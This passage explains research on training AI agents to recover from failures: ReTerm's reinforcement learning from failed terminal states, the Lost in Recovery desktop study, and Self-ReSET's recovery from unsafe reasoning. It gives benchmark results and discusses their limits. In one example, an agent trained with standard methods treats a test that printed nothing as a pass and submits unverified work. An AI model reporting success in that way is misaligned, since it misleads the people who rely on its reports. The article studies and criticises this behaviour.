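$A_i$ is the group-relative advantage, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 attempts repair the failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so rare repairs get more weight.

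As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Raising its chance of repairing a particular failure from 1% to 10% would cut the share of such groups from about 85% to 19%, so training first on the teacher's repairs can make the later reinforcement learning much more productive.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards repairs, but only indirectly. In a group that starts from a clean state, an attempt that makes a mistake and repairs it gets the same reward as one that never makes the mistake. When all 16 attempts start from a failure, an attempt can earn the reward only by repairing that failure.

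In one example from Xie and colleagues, an agent had to start a virtual machine that would accept remote logins on port 2222. Its first launch left behind a process that was still using the port, so its next launch failed. The researchers gave this situation to two trained models. The one trained with standard reinforcement learning kept rewriting its launch command with different processor and network settings, but the port stayed blocked. The one trained with ReTerm found the old process, stopped it and launched the machine.

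### How much of the gain comes from practising repairs

The table gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The percentages are consistent with a single attempt at each of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so the last column shows approximate task counts.

| Training | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's repairs | 25.8% | 23 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% | 25 |
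| ReTerm | 34.8% | 31 |

ReTerm solved about six more tasks than standard reinforcement learning. Each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so some of that lead could be luck.

ReTerm may also have had more practice than standard reinforcement learning. It made 160 attempts per round, 128 from a clean state and 32 from a failure. Xie and colleagues give no matching figure for the standard method. If that method made only the 128 clean attempts, ReTerm had 25% more practice. Even with equal totals, ReTerm would have had extra practice on tasks the model had recently failed. A fairer comparison would give the standard method 32 more clean attempts at those same tasks.

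The fine-tuning result has a similar gap. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on the teacher's clean successes, so the student may have improved simply by copying a better model. ReTerm also raised the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 73.3% to 93.3%. That test has no environment to repair, so at least part of what the model learned was more general than fixing damaged files and processes.

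The improvement carried over to other harnesses. ReTerm scored 14.6 percentage points higher than the untrained model in the harness used for training, 12.4 higher in OpenHands, 10.1 higher in Terminus-2 and 6.7 higher in mini-SWE-agent. These comparisons don't include standard reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the advantage of practising repairs carried over too.

Xie and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors in each Terminal-Bench run and judge whether the agent corrected them, then checked the results by hand. ReTerm had a higher recovery rate than standard reinforcement learning for all five types of error, but its rate was above 32% only for errors in using tools. The other four types were errors in planning, implementation, verification and resource management.

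The scoring rules may exaggerate ReTerm's lead in recovery rate. An error couldn't count as unresolved if the run passed its tests, so a model that passes more tests will tend to have a higher recovery rate even if it is no better at repairing errors.

### Whether the agent notices that it has failed

ReTerm's repair practice trains agents to diagnose and repair failures but not to notice them, because each repair attempt begins with the message "Your previous attempt failed." In ordinary use, the agent has to notice the failure itself, and Rahman and colleagues found that agents seldom do so when no error is visible.

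Terminal-Bench runs start without the message, so the higher score suggests that some of the benefit carries over. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, an agent had to build a web page that automatically showed an alert. Its test script exited without printing anything, and the model with standard reinforcement learning treated this as a pass and submitted the page. The ReTerm model identified that the test might not have run, opened the page in a browser and found no alert. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model detects such problems.

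In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) led desktop agents off course, then either let them carry on or told them to restore an earlier state. A restoration counted only if the screen matched and the remaining actions from a successful run still completed the task. The instruction raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points, so the agents could often do more than they attempted unprompted. Agents may still recover without the instruction, because they can sometimes fix a mistake without returning to an earlier state.

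The instructions helped general-purpose models more than models specially trained for desktop work. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back. The models also differed in size and origin, so this is only a possible explanation.

A stricter version of ReTerm's practice would leave out the message and mix failed states with sound ones. The agent would then have to decide whether anything needed repair, and tests could penalise it for breaking work that was already correct.

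### Returning from unsafe reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, trained models without such a message, though for a different failure, in which a model's written reasoning starts to go along with a harmful request. During training, a separate guard model finds where the reasoning first becomes unsafe, and the system saves the reasoning up to that point. The model later practises continuing from there and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. For harmless requests, it must also give a helpful answer instead of refusing. As in ReTerm, the system discards the oldest failures when its store is full.

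The researchers compared practice on the model's own failures with reinforcement learning from a fixed set of unsafe beginnings that didn't come from the model's current reasoning. On one set of adversarial requests, Qwen3-8B answered safely 95.1% of the time after practising on its own failures, 80.2% with the fixed set and 82.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model based on Llama, the figures were closer, at 94.6%, 93.0% and 87.8%. Mathematics scores stayed about the same or improved slightly, and the models still answered nearly all harmless requests.

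This is some of the best evidence for using a model's own failures, because both methods train recovery through reinforcement learning. But the model can only practise on failures that the guard detects. Recovery is also simpler here than for a command-line agent, since the model only has to redirect its reasoning and has no damaged files to repair.
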